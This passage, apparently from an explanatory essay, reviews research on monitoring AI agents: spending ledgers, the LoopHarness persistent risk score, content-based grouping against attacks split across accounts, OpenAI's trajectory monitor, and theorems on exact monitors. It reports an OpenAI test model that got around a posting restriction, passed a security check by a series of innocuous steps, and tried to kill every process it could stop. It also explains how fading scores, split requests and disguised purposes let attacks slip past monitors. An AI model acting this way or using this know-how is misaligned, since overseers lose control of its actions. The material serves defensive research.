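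Some bills arrive long after the action, so the ledger should keep each reservation until its bill comes. Releasing it early would let the agent spend the same money twice. Khan notes that the ledger still relies on what the provider reports. If an agent cancels a response halfway, for instance, the final usage report may never arrive.

Schneider's monitors must also see every relevant action, and the program must not be able to change the monitors. If the agent keeps its own balance in a file it can edit, or can order machines through a second account, the budget no longer limits its spending.

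### Sessions that start from zero

A ledger also fails if it restarts at zero with every new session, because it then limits only the total for each session, just as the daily sum in the cash-reporting rule covers only one day. According to Wu and colleagues, the safeguards that AI agents use today generally have this weakness. They reset their record of risk after each task, while the agent keeps its memory and its list of unfinished work. An attacker can therefore build on progress from earlier tasks after the safeguards have discarded the evidence of it.

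Using a better model as the monitor doesn't solve this problem if it receives no additional information. Wu and colleagues prove that if everything a monitor receives follows the same probability distribution during an attack as during harmless work, it raises the alarm equally often in both. To catch 90% of such attacks, it would have to flag 90% of harmless runs.

Their own system, LoopHarness, is for agents that work in a loop, repeatedly finding a task, carrying it out and saving the results. It surrounds the agent's existing safeguards and keeps its records from one round to the next. One of these is a risk score, which changes after each round according to

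new score = max(risk found in this round, γ × old score).

γ is normally below 1, so the score fades. But if the agent or an attacker breaks one of a set of fixed rules, for example by altering the stored memory, γ becomes 1 and the score never falls again.

Wu and colleagues show why fading alone isn't enough. Suppose the system blocks risky tasks while the score is at least θ, and an attack raises the score to ρ. An attacker who then does nothing suspicious has to wait

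k = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 and then to 0.39, so the wait is two rounds. It is just as short if the agent runs for a year.

They tested this on 200 tasks, with the following shares of successful attacks.

| Risk score | After one quiet round | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset every round | about 96% | about 96% | about 96% |
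| fading | 0% | 97% | about 96% |
| permanent | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figure for the fading score after four rounds is an estimate, based on the score being about 0.19 by then, which is low enough that the system blocks no more than it would after a reset. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing the permanent score, which is a serious drawback. In a test with the permanent score, no run completed all its tasks. A company would need someone with the authority to investigate and lower the score.

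The score is a maximum and not a sum, so many small risks don't add up in it. A separate counter does the adding. It counts irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, that break the authorization rules or come with evidence of an attack, and it stops the agent when the count reaches a budget B. For this system, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is at most

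B + m − 1 + m/δ,

where m is the largest number of irreversible actions in one round. The bound has two parts:

1. Fixed rules recognize some unauthorized actions. Before the last batch, the counter is at most B − 1, and the batch adds at most m, so the total is at most B + m − 1.
2. The rules miss other unauthorized actions, and a second AI model has to notice them. If it stops each round that contains one with a probability of at least δ, there are at most 1/δ such rounds on average, with at most m actions each.

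With B = 5 and m = 2, the bound is 10 if δ = 0.5 and 26 if δ = 0.1. The bound doesn't grow with the length of the run, but δ is an assumption, and there is no bound if δ is zero. LoopHarness would also let the agent buy eleven $99 machines, because an authorized purchase without signs of an attack doesn't raise the counter. It therefore needs to be combined with an ordinary budget.

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks of five types against each system. The attacks succeeded 88.4% to 97.6% of the time against the comparison systems and 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness, which still completed 96.9% of the harmless target tasks. But each type of attack broke a rule that one part of LoopHarness was built to check, and the other systems mostly kept no record that would have revealed the violation. When the researchers removed the relevant part, nearly all attacks of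 that type succeeded. The experiment therefore confirms that the parts work, but not how well they would stop unfamiliar attacks.

A second test used held-out tasks and attacks that left evidence within a single round. Over 20 rounds, 6.2% of the attacks succeeded against the ordinary safeguards and none against LoopHarness. All the results come from one combination of models and one run of each experiment.

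### Whose actions share a ledger

A ledger has to cover everyone whose actions add to the same harm. For the company's cloud account, that includes staff and other agents, who are easy to cover because all their purchases appear on one bill.

Enforcing a budget is much harder for a company that offers AI agents to the public. Someone who wants to misuse the agents can open many accounts and give each a small, harmless-looking part of the work. A separate ledger for each account then records only a fraction of the total, and a single ledger for all customers would mix the attack with everyone else's ordinary work.

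Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group requests by content instead of by account:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A program turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar requests from any account.
3. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

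The third step sets a budget for the total suspicion score across a group of related requests, rather than a single account. Several moderate scores can together trigger a review, even if none would have done so alone.

The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
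|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | with groups | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | with groups | 65.8% | 1.47% |

About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor, because the language model reviewed so few groups. However, even a false alarm rate of 1.47% means about 400 refusals among 27,200 harmless conversations. The monitor also caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic, and a large provider may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

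Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the system. They could delay detection by making related requests look unrelated, so Brown and colleagues changed the system to compare each request with several groups instead of one. They say a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence. The system also unexpectedly caught people who tried variations of the same trick from different accounts.

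### Judging what a sequence is for

Some harmful sequences of actions use up nothing that a budget tracks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such cases from the company's internal testing of a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one, staff had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got around its restrictions and published them. In another, a security check blocked the model, which then got past the check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

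OpenAI paused the model's use and changed its safeguards. A new monitor checks the whole *trajectory*, meaning everything the model has done so far in a session, for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI repeated a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but it gives no figures, and the model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way each time. OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low in severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, but it failed to run, so the rating seems to depend partly on luck. The first version of the safeguards also interrupted harmless work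 too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

A monitor of this kind and a ledger have almost opposite strengths.

| | Ledger that adds | Model that reads the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | the cost assigned to each action | instructions, actions and results, in order |
| Catches | many small costs that exceed a limit together | steps that together serve a forbidden purpose |
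| Misses | harm that nobody assigned a cost to | disguised purposes, and totals it doesn't add up correctly |
| Running cost | one addition per action | a call to a language model for each review |
| Typical error | blocks useful work close to the limit | interrupts harmless work at any point |

The ledger easily catches the eleven $99 purchases, but a model reviewing them might rate every one as reasonable. The reviewing model would more easily catch OpenAI's model getting around the security check, which the ledger might miss. Assigning better weights to actions helps the ledger catch harms that somebody foresaw, whereas the reviewing model can also flag some that nobody did.

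Reviewing long sessions can take a lot of computation. In a session with 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each, a model that rereads the session so far after every step reads about 250 million tokens. If it does so only every 50 steps, it reads 5.25 million, but the agent can take up to 50 steps before the next review. Storing intermediate results between reviews reduces the computation but doesn't remove this trade-off.

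Budgets and rules against harmful aims also differ in what a monitor can guarantee. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a monitor *exact* if it stops every forbidden sequence before the forbidden step and never stops a permitted one. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden. When the amount each action uses is known, an algorithm can do this for a budget by adding up the amounts. Some rules have no such algorithm, and any monitor that catches every violation of one of these rules also stops infinitely many permitted sequences. The theorem does not give error rates for monitors in practice, and it usually does not apply to rules against harmful aims because they are too vague.

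An agent that is shown its own record can still break the rules. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with projects in which an agent had to carry out each step once, in the right order, and respect cancellations. Without extra reasoning at each turn, a large model completed 38% of the projects correctly from the conversation alone, 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with direct instructions at each turn, and 98% when a program also refused any action that contradicted the record. With extra reasoning, the instructions alone worked about as well as the refusals.

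In another test, where the agent had to recognize from ordinary text that a task was due, a smaller model did worse with refusals than with the conversation alone. The program issuing the refusals had to make the same judgement and sometimes got it wrong. Automatic blocking therefore suits a ledger, which needs only recorded costs and a limit. When a model judges the agent's purpose, it is safer to pause the session and ask a person, as OpenAI does. But with 1,000 harmless sessions a day and a 3% false alarm rate, someone has to review 30 paused sessions every day, and may review them less carefully as the weeks pass.
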